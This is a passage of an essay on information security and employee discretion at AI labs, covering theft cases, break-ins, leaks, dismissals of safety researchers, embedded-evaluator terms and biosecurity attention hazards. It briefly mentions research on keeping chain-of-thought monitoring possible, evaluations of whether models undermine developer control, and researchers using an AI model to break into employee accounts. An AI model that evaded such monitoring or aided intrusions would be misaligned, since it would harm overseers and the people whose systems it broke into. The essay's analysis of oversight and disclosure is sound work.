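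xAI discovered the copying in a routine security review after Li had left, according to PPC Land's *xAI sues former engineer for allegedly stealing ChatGPT-beating technology*. The company says that he admitted it in a handwritten document and again in person, each time with his lawyer present. These remain one side's claims in a civil suit. In September 2025 a judge issued a temporary restraining order against Li, which his lawyer had accepted would happen. The lawyer was worried that parts of the order could force Li to incriminate himself in a possible criminal case, as Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) describes. An order of this kind is a precaution and doesn't decide whether he took the files.

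xAI told the court that its precautions included background checks, security training for all employees, and a further course for those who handled sensitive data, followed by an assessment of whether they had understood it. Li had also signed an agreement to keep xAI's information confidential during and after his employment. If the allegations are true, none of this stopped an employee who had decided to take the files. An assessment of understanding can't identify people who know the rules and intend to break them.

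xAI separately sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring xAI's staff in order to obtain its secrets. Judge Rita Lin dismissed that suit in February 2026 and again in June, the second time without letting xAI amend it. She held that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to take secrets, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) reports. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) gives more of her reasoning. She considered it a routine part of hiring to ask candidates about past projects, and feared that a ruling for xAI could make employers liable whenever they did so.

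Her ruling largely leaves candidates to decide how much to say, so their discretion matters a good deal. A researcher who would never copy a file may still explain an unpublished training method to an interviewer because it is the most impressive thing they have done, and may not notice that they have revealed a capability insight. The interviewer's company can use the idea immediately, and the security team has no upload to find.

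Apple sued OpenAI in July 2026. According to CTech's *Apple's lawsuit puts OpenAI's AI hardware dream under scrutiny*, Apple alleges that OpenAI encouraged recruits to disclose confidential information before they left Apple, and told them how to get round Apple's security procedures. The suit concerns the design of devices rather than AI models, and Apple has not proved its claims. If they are true, a recruit with better judgment might have refused, although refusing a future employer also takes courage.

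In the most recent case, on 30 September 2026, OpenAI found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, the following week. AP's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* reports that security footage showed Alfozan near the room, which he was not authorized to enter, about six times in September. It also reports that after finding the recorder, OpenAI installed a camera in the room, which filmed him going in and checking behind the television.

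Prosecutors have charged Alfozan with intercepting conversations or trying to, which carries up to five years in prison. He has not been convicted. The AZB's *FBI Arrests Former OpenAI Engineer Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* reports that someone installed the recorder around 28 September and that investigators could not at first read its encrypted data. As a result, nobody has said publicly whether it captured anything important. OpenAI dismissed Alfozan and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken source code, customer data or model weights.

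If the charge is true, discretion would not have helped here either. However careful the executives were elsewhere, they had no reason to hold back in a room meant for confidential talk.

### Wide internal access at OpenAI

Ding's lawyers argued that many of the documents he took were open to a large group of Google's employees and contractors, as Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026) reports. The jury still convicted him, but if the lawyers were right about access, Google was depending on the good conduct of everyone in that group.

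OpenAI's staff had worried about security for years, according to a Reuters investigation that NDTV carried in November 2026. The investigation relies mainly on five people familiar with the company's practices. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access to the code could see technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their work. It also kept much of its research documentation on Slack and GitHub. Some employees raised security concerns with senior leaders and the board even before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors than about security.

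OpenAI disputes part of this account. It told Reuters that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, that the monorepo doesn't contain the model weights, and that it now regularly reviews the security of its internal tools. One of the five people agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work. According to another person, a senior executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to work on security infrastructure in August 2026.

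Three incidents show how wide access can help an intruder. In 2023 an outsider broke into OpenAI and took details about its GPT-4 model. OpenAI said that the hacker had reached only Slack channels open to the whole company, which means that OpenAI had been sharing those details with all its staff. In July 2026 three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used one of Anthropic's models to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts. From there they reached some internal systems, including the monorepo, and then told OpenAI what they had found. In October another security firm, Cathedral Systems, said that it had got into Slack channels where Anthropic's staff discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic gave a much less serious description, saying that the data accessed included some business contact details and basic account records.

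A rough calculation shows how much wide access worsens the effect of one person's lapse. Suppose 1,000 employees work on 20 projects, with 50 people on each, and each employee has a one in a thousand chance per year of letting an intruder into their account. The table gives the chance that an intruder reaches a particular project within a year.

| Who can read the project | Chance of exposure | Chance if every employee is twice as careful |
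|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 employees | about 63% | about 39% |
| Only the 50 who work on it | about 5% | about 2.5% |

The numbers are invented, but the comparison doesn't depend much on them. Restricting access also reduces the damage from each lapse, since an intruder who gets into one account finds one project instead of twenty. The calculation leaves out the company's other defences and, like the earlier ones, treats lapses as independent.

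AI has made wide access more dangerous. The people who spoke to Reuters described the monorepo as dense and complicated. That may have put off some attackers in the past, but AI agents can now search that much material. An employee who wants to steal something can use similar tools to find it without knowing where the company keeps it. According to the court filing in Alfozan's case, he used an AI tool meant for OpenAI's staff to find internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia.

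There are also reasons to keep information open. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to maintain a fairly open research culture, partly because it attracts staff and helps them come up with ideas. Extra security can slow the work down. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". Restricting access may also prevent safety staff from noticing a problem in a project that isn't theirs. A company that keeps access wide for these reasons needs much more discretion from each employee, including those whose work isn't sensitive.

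The employees who warned OpenAI's leaders did what discretion requires of someone who discovers a danger, which is to take it to people who can act on it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at the company, wrote an internal memo in 2023 titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" and shared it with some board members after the break-in that year. If the five people's account is right, the warnings had little effect for a long time. An employer gains little from selecting people who are willing to raise concerns unless managers respond to those concerns.

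### Accidental exposures

In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally exposed unpublished drafts and, in a separate incident, source code for its programming tool, Claude Code. Both exposures happened without anyone betraying the company or telling a friend a secret.

An accidental exposure can begin with one wrong setting or one extra file in a software release. The person who makes the mistake may be extremely careful in conversation and know exactly which documents are confidential, but not realise that they are sharing anything. Greater discretion would help only if it included the habit of checking what a file contains before sending it. A company can get more reliable protection by making storage private by default and having a program or a second person check each release.

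Discretion can still matter after an accidental exposure, because a prompt report lets the company remove an exposed draft before many people read it. If source code has leaked, the company can at least search it for passwords to change and security flaws to fix.

Quartz's *The many ways AI has been used to spill secrets* describes three reported disclosures by employees of the electronics company Samsung. One pasted source code into ChatGPT to get help with a faulty database, another entered confidential code to find a fix for broken equipment, and a third submitted an entire meeting so that the chatbot could write the minutes. Samsung isn't a frontier AI company, but these lapses are much closer to failures of discretion than Anthropic's exposures were, because the employees chose to send the information. They apparently didn't consider that another company would receive it, and a moment's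 thought could have prevented all three disclosures.

People in AI safety could easily do the same. An evaluator who asks one company's model to tidy up notes on a rival's unreleased system has shown those notes to a competitor. The evaluator may think of this as using a tool rather than telling someone a secret.

### Leaks to the press and trading on secrets

Meta dismissed employees in 2025 over leaks to the press. Outsiders can infer from a dismissal that the employer believes someone broke its rules, but they usually can't learn from it exactly what the person disclosed or why, and no court has to check whether the employer was right.

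Whether more discretion would have prevented a leak depends partly on the person's motive. Some people talk to reporters because they enjoy being a source, or because they don't realise that an apparently harmless detail completes a story. Better judgment about who should have the information would stop many of these leaks. Others have thought carefully and concluded that the public ought to know. They may be mistaken, but a company that wants fewer leaks of this kind would do better to offer its staff someone independent to take their concerns to.

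It isn't obvious that the public would have been better off if the sources for Reuters' investigation of OpenAI had been more discreet. The people who described the company's security weaknesses may have done so without permission, in which case the article contains leaks. It may also have created an attention hazard by telling attackers about the monorepo, though Hacktron's researchers had already reached it. But staff had raised the problem internally for years, and after Reuters asked OpenAI for comment, the company announced that it was planning its next "internal security sprint".

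OpenAI also reportedly dismissed an employee for using confidential information to trade on a prediction market, where people bet on future events. Trading can leak a secret even if the trader tells nobody. If a few large bets raise the market's estimate of the chance that a company will release a new model this month from 20% to 60%, a rival that follows the market has reason to suspect that someone knows about a launch, and may bring forward its own.

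An employee who makes such a bet might not have thought about what it reveals to others, which would be a failure of discretion. But the main fault is using an employer's secrets for personal profit. A clear ban on trading addresses that more directly than trying to hire people with good judgment, and the company can enforce the ban without showing that any particular bet revealed anything.

### How much of the record concerns discretion

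The next table sorts the incidents by their main cause. It leaves out OpenAI's dismissals of Aschenbrenner in 2024 and of three researchers in 2026, because those disputes are partly about whether the sharing was wrong.

| Incident | Standing of the claim | Main cause | Would more discretion have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google | Convicted of theft; appealing | Disloyalty | No |
| Li, xAI | Alleged in a civil suit | Disloyalty, if true | No |
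| Alfozan, OpenAI | Charged | Disloyalty, if true | No |
| Apple's former staff | Alleged in a civil suit | Disloyalty and pressure from a recruiter, if true | Perhaps, if recruits had refused |
| Break-ins at OpenAI and Anthropic | Companies accept that outsiders got in, but Anthropic's account of what they reached differs from the intruders' | Outside attack, made worse by wide access | Mostly not |
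| Anthropic's exposures | Reported | Faulty process | Only through more careful checking |
| Leaks at Meta | The employer's finding | Mixed or unknown motives | Probably some of them |
| Trading at OpenAI | Reported | Personal gain | In part |

A lack of discretion is a likely main cause of only one entry, the leaks to the press. Counting entries is a crude measure, since the entry for Meta may involve several employees and the entry for Ding only one. Even so, these incidents give an employer more reason to limit access, watch for unusual copying and check releases than to look for especially discreet people.

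The way incidents become public makes this conclusion less secure. Copying a file leaves a record on a computer, and someone can find a hidden microphone, but a conversation over dinner usually leaves no evidence. If a researcher describes a new training method to a friend at another company, neither has a reason to report it, and the researcher's employer may never connect the conversation with its rival's sudden progress. Careless talk could therefore be much more common than theft and still be almost absent from the public record.

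Companies also choose what to publicise. They have to go public if they want a court to return their files or a prosecutor to charge someone. They gain little by announcing that an employee said too much at a party, and may deal with it through a private warning. Thieves skilled enough to avoid being caught are also missing from the record. Nobody can therefore work out from these incidents what share of leaks comes from poor discretion, or how many leaks a company with a given number of employees should expect.

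Cases where someone stays silent about a danger are even harder to find. If an engineer noticed that a safeguard didn't work and told nobody, no file would be missing and no employer would have a reason to sue. The engineer's silence might come to light only if the safeguard later let something through and investigators asked who had known.

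## Disputes over sharing with outside safety researchers

An engineer who reports a problem has to decide whom to tell, and an employer may regard the disclosure as a leak. OpenAI dismissed researchers amid such disputes in April 2024 and again around 1 October 2026, both times accusing them of mishandling sensitive information. Those who have spoken publicly say the sharing was a normal part of working there.

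### Aschenbrenner's memo and planning document

In April 2024 the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI had dismissed two researchers for allegedly leaking information. Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on a team meant to keep AI safe for society. He was an ally of chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, who had taken part in a failed attempt to remove chief executive Sam Altman a few months earlier. Pavel Izmailov worked on reasoning and had spent time on the safety team. The site relied on one unnamed source and could not say what either man had allegedly leaked. What Izmailov allegedly leaked never became public, so outsiders cannot judge whether his dismissal was fair.

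Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* summarises the account Aschenbrenner gave in a June 2024 podcast interview. He said that most of the colleagues and leaders who first saw his internal memo on OpenAI's weak security told him it was helpful. The board members who later received it pressed the company's leaders about security. He said that the leaders were very unhappy about this and that the human resources department gave him a formal warning.

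OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner several months later over a different document. He had written about the preparations, safety and security measures that future AI would need, and had shared the text with some researchers outside the company. He said that this was "totally normal" at OpenAI at the time and that he had removed anything sensitive first. According to him, OpenAI objected to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027 or 2028. AGI is roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. He also said the company told him that he would have received only a warning if not for the security memo. OpenAI did not respond to Transformer's request for comment.

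If his account is right, OpenAI punished him more severely for reporting a danger to people who could act on it. A memo to the board does not give outsiders the company's secrets, though managers may dislike an employee going over their heads.

The planning document is harder to judge. Aschenbrenner pointed out that OpenAI had already published its aim of solving alignment within four years, which implies a similar date. The line about when the company expected to build AGI probably revealed little, because a reader could have guessed it from that aim, although a deadline for safety research is not the same as a forecast for AGI. His assurance that he had removed the sensitive parts is weaker evidence, because the dispute was over which parts were sensitive, and he had decided that himself.

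### The dismissals of October 2026

The second dispute began with a disagreement over how AI models should reason. Staff can look for signs of misbehaviour by reading a model's written chain of thought. In 2025 Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni led a paper that urged developers to keep this kind of monitoring possible. By the summer of 2026 both worked at OpenAI, and staff at several companies were discussing designs that could reason for longer while writing down fewer of the steps. The Wall Street Journal describes what followed in an investigation that the Hindustan Times carried as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

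Some designs make a model more powerful but reveal less of its thinking. A rival could use information about such a design to build a stronger model, but nobody can argue against the design on safety grounds without revealing something about it. On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique of this kind. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the report "confused", but he also worried about starting a race to build models that nobody can monitor.

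Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, had drafted a proposal for companies to avoid these designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel with about two dozen members, including Pachocki, and later wrote a similar proposal with colleagues. He says he discussed his proposal with a board member and a senior executive, OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it, and he removed company secrets before sharing it. Korbak, by contrast, talked to Greenblatt as OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. METR had hired Greenblatt to help examine the logs. Korbak and Greenblatt communicated on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

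Within weeks of The Information's article, OpenAI began to investigate the leak. Its security staff questioned Balesni, Korbak and a third safety researcher, Jasmine Wang, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The staff found some of the researchers had set their Signal messages to disappear. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. A week later OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information, and the three deny sharing any with anyone outside the company.

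The next table lists the reasons each researcher reports hearing. It draws on the Journal's investigation, on The Indian Express (2026), which printed several of the public statements, and on ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

| Researcher | Reason the researcher reports | The researcher's answer | OpenAI's public comment on the point |
|---|---|---|---|
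| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and nobody told him which messages were at fault | Signal was not an approved channel, but its use was not the only reason for the dismissals |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He had permission, and removed sensitive details before sharing | The same |
| Wang | Repeatedly opening an executive's email | She had asked to lose this access almost a year earlier, opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once | The access itself was not the problem |

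Korbak and Balesni say that OpenAI's leaders cited the disappearing messages as a reason for dismissing them. Korbak calls the setting a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. It protects a conversation if someone steals the phone, but it also destroys the record that could show whether a person leaked anything. An employee who is allowed to discuss sensitive work with outsiders would do better to use an employer-approved channel that keeps messages, partly for their own protection. Still, using the wrong app is weak evidence of a leak, especially if colleagues did the same.

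On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they wrote that they were not The Information's source, had acted "within the working norms of the time", and had coordinated their outside contacts with directors and senior executives. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to host outside evaluators, preserve its ability to monitor its models, and continue to let its safety researchers talk openly with others in the field. They also worried that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

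OpenAI replied the next day that it had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). The company said the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information, that it forgives mistakes made in good faith, and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It also agreed with the letter about monitoring and about working with outside safety groups.

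OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three mishandled, who received it, or which of them did what. Press reports differ on what the information was about. The Journal says the leak investigation concerned the internal designs of models, while *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information related to the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. The phrase "breach of trust" could refer to something much worse than the researchers have admitted, or it could be a harsher description of the same conduct.

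An employer can reasonably stay silent to protect its former staff's privacy and to avoid spreading a leaked secret further. But these reasons don't explain why the company would withhold the details from the three researchers, who already know whatever they shared. The researchers say they never received a written explanation. Without one, they can't give a specific defence, and their former colleagues can't learn which conduct to avoid.

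### What embedded evaluators may see and publish

In their letter, the three also asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Two companies have since described such arrangements in more detail.

Anthropic has agreed to give METR staff "employee-like access", including office space, hardware and internal tools. Employees should share information with METR except in certain categories, including model architectures, that Anthropic considers especially likely to leak. Under this agreement, employees need to recognise the exceptions but do not have to justify each conversation.

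The exception matters, however, because a model's architecture can determine how much of its reasoning anyone can read. Balesni and Korbak had raised this concern at OpenAI. METR could still test how well a model's written reasoning predicts what it does, so it might detect a loss of visibility without learning the cause. It would be less able to warn about a design that Anthropic had planned but not yet built.

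On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced terms with four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company linked the terms to its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that leading AI companies had signed in September. The table gives the main subject of each assessment.

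| Assessor | Subject | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception | Six weeks from early December, with a longer assessment intended for 2027 |
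| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of Transluce's pilot. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends and decides whether to grant further access. Transluce takes no payment and controls what its report says, but OpenAI can read the report before publication and request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. In return, Transluce can disclose which requests OpenAI refused and how the restrictions affected its conclusions. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete findings.

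Apollo Research has a similar right to explain its limits, and it treats this right as essential in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not merely because the information looks bad. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may speak with, although Apollo can suggest names.

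Under Apollo's rule, quoted in the newsletter thezvi, Apollo cannot publish information from discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, an engineer might mention that nobody was watching an important monitor for two weeks. If Apollo finds logs that prove this, it can publish the finding, subject to redaction. Otherwise, it has to ask OpenAI for confirmation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report only the refusal and how it limits the conclusions.

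This rule helps keep employees' mistakes and careless remarks from being published as findings. But it also gives the company considerable control over testimony that only its staff can provide. A request for confirmation may reveal who spoke, since few people will have known about the problem and OpenAI approved the list of interviewees. Staff who saw three colleagues lose their jobs over contacts with outsiders might prefer to say nothing.

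Critics compared the terms with Altman's September promise of "employee-like access" for outside evaluators. Transluce itself writes that its access is "not comparable". Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate and gives each different terms. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the objection rests mostly on what OpenAI and the assessors have published. For instance, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed in October.

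Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports further criticism from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale. She said interviews with staff help evaluators find their blind spots, but that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack. If an employee contacts Apollo without prior approval, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they discuss anything substantive. Korbak thought OpenAI was quietly retreating from an "awkward overpromise". According to thezvi, none of the assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

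OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and can request company statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors would have deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

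The critics are right that the terms fall short of the September promise. Apollo argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that evaluators need access equivalent to an employee's, but it accepted less as a first step. The four assessors will still see material that outside evaluators have rarely seen. Limited access may be enough for Transluce to judge a particular set of tests, but it is much less suitable for discovering a problem that nobody has told the assessor to look for, such as one that engineers are discussing on Slack.

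The terms also reduce how much discretion each person needs. If OpenAI decides in advance who may talk and checks every report, a careless assessor can do less damage. The drawback is that employees of the company being assessed decide what information leaves it.

### Where discretion ends and whistleblowing begins

An employee who thinks the company is hiding a danger may want to go further than an approved interview. Under Californian law, the employee's protection depends heavily on who receives the information. Charlie Bullock of the research institute LawAI, whom Nolan quotes, explains that existing law protects whistleblowers who tell the government, law enforcement or people inside their company, but not those who tell the press or a private organisation. He knew of no law that would cover disclosures to an outside safety group and thought there probably shouldn't be one. He withheld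 judgment on whether OpenAI was right to dismiss the three.

California's SB 53 added protections for staff at large AI developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not punish these employees for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The company must also provide an anonymous internal channel. Aschenbrenner's memo might qualify today if he could show that the weakness posed such a danger. His planning document would not, because he sent it to private researchers. The act probably doesn't cover embedded evaluators either, because outside organisations employ them.

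European law goes further in both respects. The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive covers contractors and their staff as well as employees, and the AI Act applies it to reports of violations of that act. The directive also protects people who go public in some cases, such as when the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent. In the United States, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that senators introduced in 2025, would protect people who report certain dangers and violations to federal agencies, to Congress or within their company. These include security lapses that could let a foreign entity obtain AI technology, which was the subject of Aschenbrenner's memo.

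In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, known as "A Right to Warn", asking for something broader than the American rules. Futurism's *Whistleblowers Say OpenAI Broke Promise to Rigorously Test AI for Danger* notes that they described a culture of retaliation that had silenced safety concerns. They asked companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation, and not to punish people who publicly disclosed confidential information about risks after other routes had failed. They accepted that staff should first use an adequate internal process if one existed, and should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. Their proposal therefore still requires discretion, because employees must judge whether earlier attempts have failed and how much confidential information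 the public needs.

The signatories also asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism. OpenAI's former exit agreements required departing staff to stay silent and allowed the company to take back stock options it had already granted them. Altman said that the company removed these clauses in May 2024, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. Unlike a confidentiality agreement, which protects particular information, a promise not to criticise also covers opinions and facts that are already public. Such a promise can protect an employer's reputation, but it doesn't make hazardous information any safer, so willingness to sign one isn't evidence of a person's discretion.

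OpenAI now has written protections for people who raise concerns. It has said that staff may report to government agencies, that it forbids retaliation, and that staff have had an anonymous reporting line since April 2024. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lists AI safety concerns among the things to report. AIWI, a group that urges AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, called an earlier version the most comprehensive public commitment of its kind from a frontier AI company.

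The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026) gave Meta reasonable scores for the quality of its whistleblowing policy, but found that the company undermined the policy by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. Staff are likely to learn more from what happened to the last colleague who complained than from the policy.

### Whether a demand for trust tests loyalty

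"Breach of trust" can mean that someone shared secrets carelessly or that managers no longer regard them as an ally. An employer could therefore use a requirement that staff be trustworthy to remove critics.

Aschenbrenner's account is the most direct evidence for this. He said that before his dismissal a company lawyer asked him whether he and his team were loyal to OpenAI, what he thought about government involvement in AGI, and what he had been doing while the board tried to remove Altman. Aschenbrenner was one of very few employees who had not signed a letter calling for Altman's return. A person's views on government have little bearing on whether a document contained a secret, though an investigator may need to ask about a suspect's motives. If the lawyer asked these questions, OpenAI was looking into more than Aschenbrenner's discretion, but the evidence is one man's recollection of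 a conversation.

The evidence from 2026 is less direct. All three researchers had publicly expressed alarm about AI. Wang had signed a petition asking the American government to slow frontier AI development, and she guessed that its 1,386 signatories made up 8 to 10% of employees at the leading laboratories. If one in ten OpenAI employees were outspoken critics, and the company had picked three employees at random, there would be only a 0.1% chance that all three were critics.

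OpenAI was looking into contacts with outside safety researchers, and critics are more likely than others to have such contacts, so the three were not a random sample of staff. If two thirds of the staff with close ties to those researchers were critics, three people drawn at random from that group would all be critics about 30% of the time. The two-thirds figure is invented, but the example shows why the dismissal of three critics is weak evidence of a purge. Better evidence would be whether other employees used Signal in the same way or shared similar documents, and what happened to them.

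Korbak's posts count somewhat against the idea that OpenAI demanded public agreement. Shortly before his dismissal, as thezvi records, he wrote that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. But a company might tolerate public criticism and still punish someone who helped outsiders investigate it. Korbak believes his concerns about monitoring were the real reason for his dismissal. Neither side has published anything that settles the matter.

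Employers have a good answer to part of this complaint. Staff can't each decide which secrets to share, because the company would then depend on the least careful person's judgment. Suppose twenty researchers each send a document to an outsider after removing whatever they consider sensitive, and each has a 5% chance of missing a capability insight. The chance that at least one insight gets out is about 64%. If a second person checks every document and catches half of the mistakes, the chance falls to about 40%. An employee who believes a company's rule is wrong can argue against it or take the concern to a regulator, but ignoring the rule is unsafe even with good intentions.

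This answer works only if staff could know the rule. OpenAI refers to "clear policies", while the researchers describe permission from senior people and working norms that later seemed to change. If Balesni had permission to speak to Greenblatt and removed the secrets first, he was not making up his own rules, though he may still have exceeded that permission. The public can't tell without knowing its terms.

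An employer can make a trust requirement harder to misuse by writing down who may speak to which outsiders, about what, and through which channel. When it dismisses someone for breaking these rules, it can give that person the reason in writing and let an independent reviewer compare the case with others, without exposing the confidential information. OpenAI already plans to give its Safety and Security Committee the unredacted version of Transluce's findings, and it could also give the committee the evidence behind a dismissal. But the committee belongs to the board of OpenAI's own foundation, so a reviewer with no tie to the company would reassure staff more.

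## Contested disclosures in the life sciences

Outsiders can't see what the researchers OpenAI dismissed had shared, so they can't judge whether it was too much. Biologists have had similar disputes over papers that anyone can read. Much of the caution in biosecurity, the effort to prevent the deliberate misuse of biology, comes from a few of these papers and a message found on a computer in Kabul.

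### The al-Qaeda memo

After the American-led invasion of Afghanistan in 2001, the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Alan Cullison bought two computers in Kabul. The seller claimed that they came from the office of Muhammad Atif, the head of al-Qaeda's military committee. They held a message to Atif from Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, dated 15 April 1999. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* quotes Zawahiri as writing of biological weapons that "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them". He added that the enemy had done this by repeatedly expressing concern about how simple they were to produce.

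People in biosecurity often cite this message as an example of an attention hazard. Lewis and colleagues accept al-Zawahiri's explanation and give an older parallel. When Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol of 1925, Japan concluded that the weapons must be useful and began developing its own.

Other sources explain al-Qaeda's interest differently. George Tenet, a former CIA director, dated it to the 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway by the cult Aum Shinrikyo. The Combating Terrorism Center notes that al-Qaeda already had a committee for weapons of mass destruction in the structure it formalised in the early 1990s. Harmouch (2026) traces the group's programmes to a longstanding ambition, which bin Laden described as a religious duty. These accounts are compatible with the message if the group already wanted weapons of mass destruction and Western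 warnings led it to take biological ones more seriously.

If a warning did influence al-Zawahiri, it need not have contained anything secret. It may have been a television appearance in November 1997, in which the US defence secretary, William Cohen, held up a bag of sugar to show how small an amount of anthrax could threaten Washington. He was trying to alert the public, and he gave no instructions. Al-Zawahiri remembered the claim that the weapons were easy to make, which a speaker can often leave out without weakening the case for better defences. No known attack resulted from al-Qaeda's programme, so the warnings may have done more good than harm even if they encouraged it.

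### Mousepox

Policymakers first took serious notice of dual-use research in 2001, according to *Dual-use decision making*, because of an experiment on mice. Ron Jackson, of the Australian research agency CSIRO, and Ian Ramshaw, of the Australian National University, altered the mousepox virus while trying to make a contraceptive vaccine for controlling pest mice. They found that the new version killed even vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so the result raised the possibility that someone could make a vaccine-resistant form of smallpox.

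According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 4.0*, two committees, one at CSIRO and one advising the Australian government, reviewed the researchers' proposal before the work began. The researchers had mentioned that the virus might kill the mice but thought this unlikely. Jackson recalls that neither committee raised any issue beyond routine containment. After the experiment, he and Ramshaw consulted colleagues and two leading smallpox experts, Donald Henderson and Frank Fenner, who saw no reason to suppress the result.

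The head of CSIRO also contacted the government, which did not object because the work had not violated the treaty that bans biological weapons. This test was narrow, since a peaceful experiment can comply with the treaty and still help someone who intends to break it. The *Journal of Virology* published the paper in February 2001, and there is no public sign that anyone withheld part of it.

Jackson defended publication as a warning. *Killer Virus Sparks Bioweapon Fears*, a Reuters report reposted by GMWatch, quotes him as saying that he and Ramshaw wanted people to know that "this potentially dangerous technology is available". The Australian government reasoned that another group might otherwise make a similar virus without realising what it could do. Some security experts also welcomed the paper because it showed that vaccines alone might not be enough against smallpox, and it prompted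 work on drugs.

Critics replied that information about how to manipulate smallpox could only endanger society. Another group at the same institution thought the result was predictable and that nobody should have attempted the experiment. This objection applies more strongly to the experiment than to the paper, since an expert learns little from a predictable result. Jackson made a related point in his defence, saying that four earlier papers had described a similar effect in another pox virus.

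The mousepox paper caused an outcry that the earlier papers had not, partly because of publicity. Shortly before publication, Ramshaw gave *New Scientist* an interview on another subject and mentioned the mousepox result and what it implied for smallpox vaccines. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the magazine prepared an article to coincide with the paper, and Jackson thought the article sensationalised the work. Coverage revived in October 2001, when someone posted letters containing anthrax to American politicians and journalists. The letters were unrelated to mousepox, but they made stories about biological weapons more urgent. CSIRO eventually stopped giving interviews about the work.

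Ramshaw's interview worked if he wanted to warn the public, as Jackson said they did, but it was a failure of discretion if he wanted to limit attention to the smallpox implication. Lewis and colleagues also mention stories of other researchers who got a surprising and possibly dangerous result, threw away their virus stocks and published nothing. Their silence leaves no record to compare with the mousepox case, so nobody can say how common such researchers are or whether they prevented any harm.

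### The H5N1 papers and the advisory board

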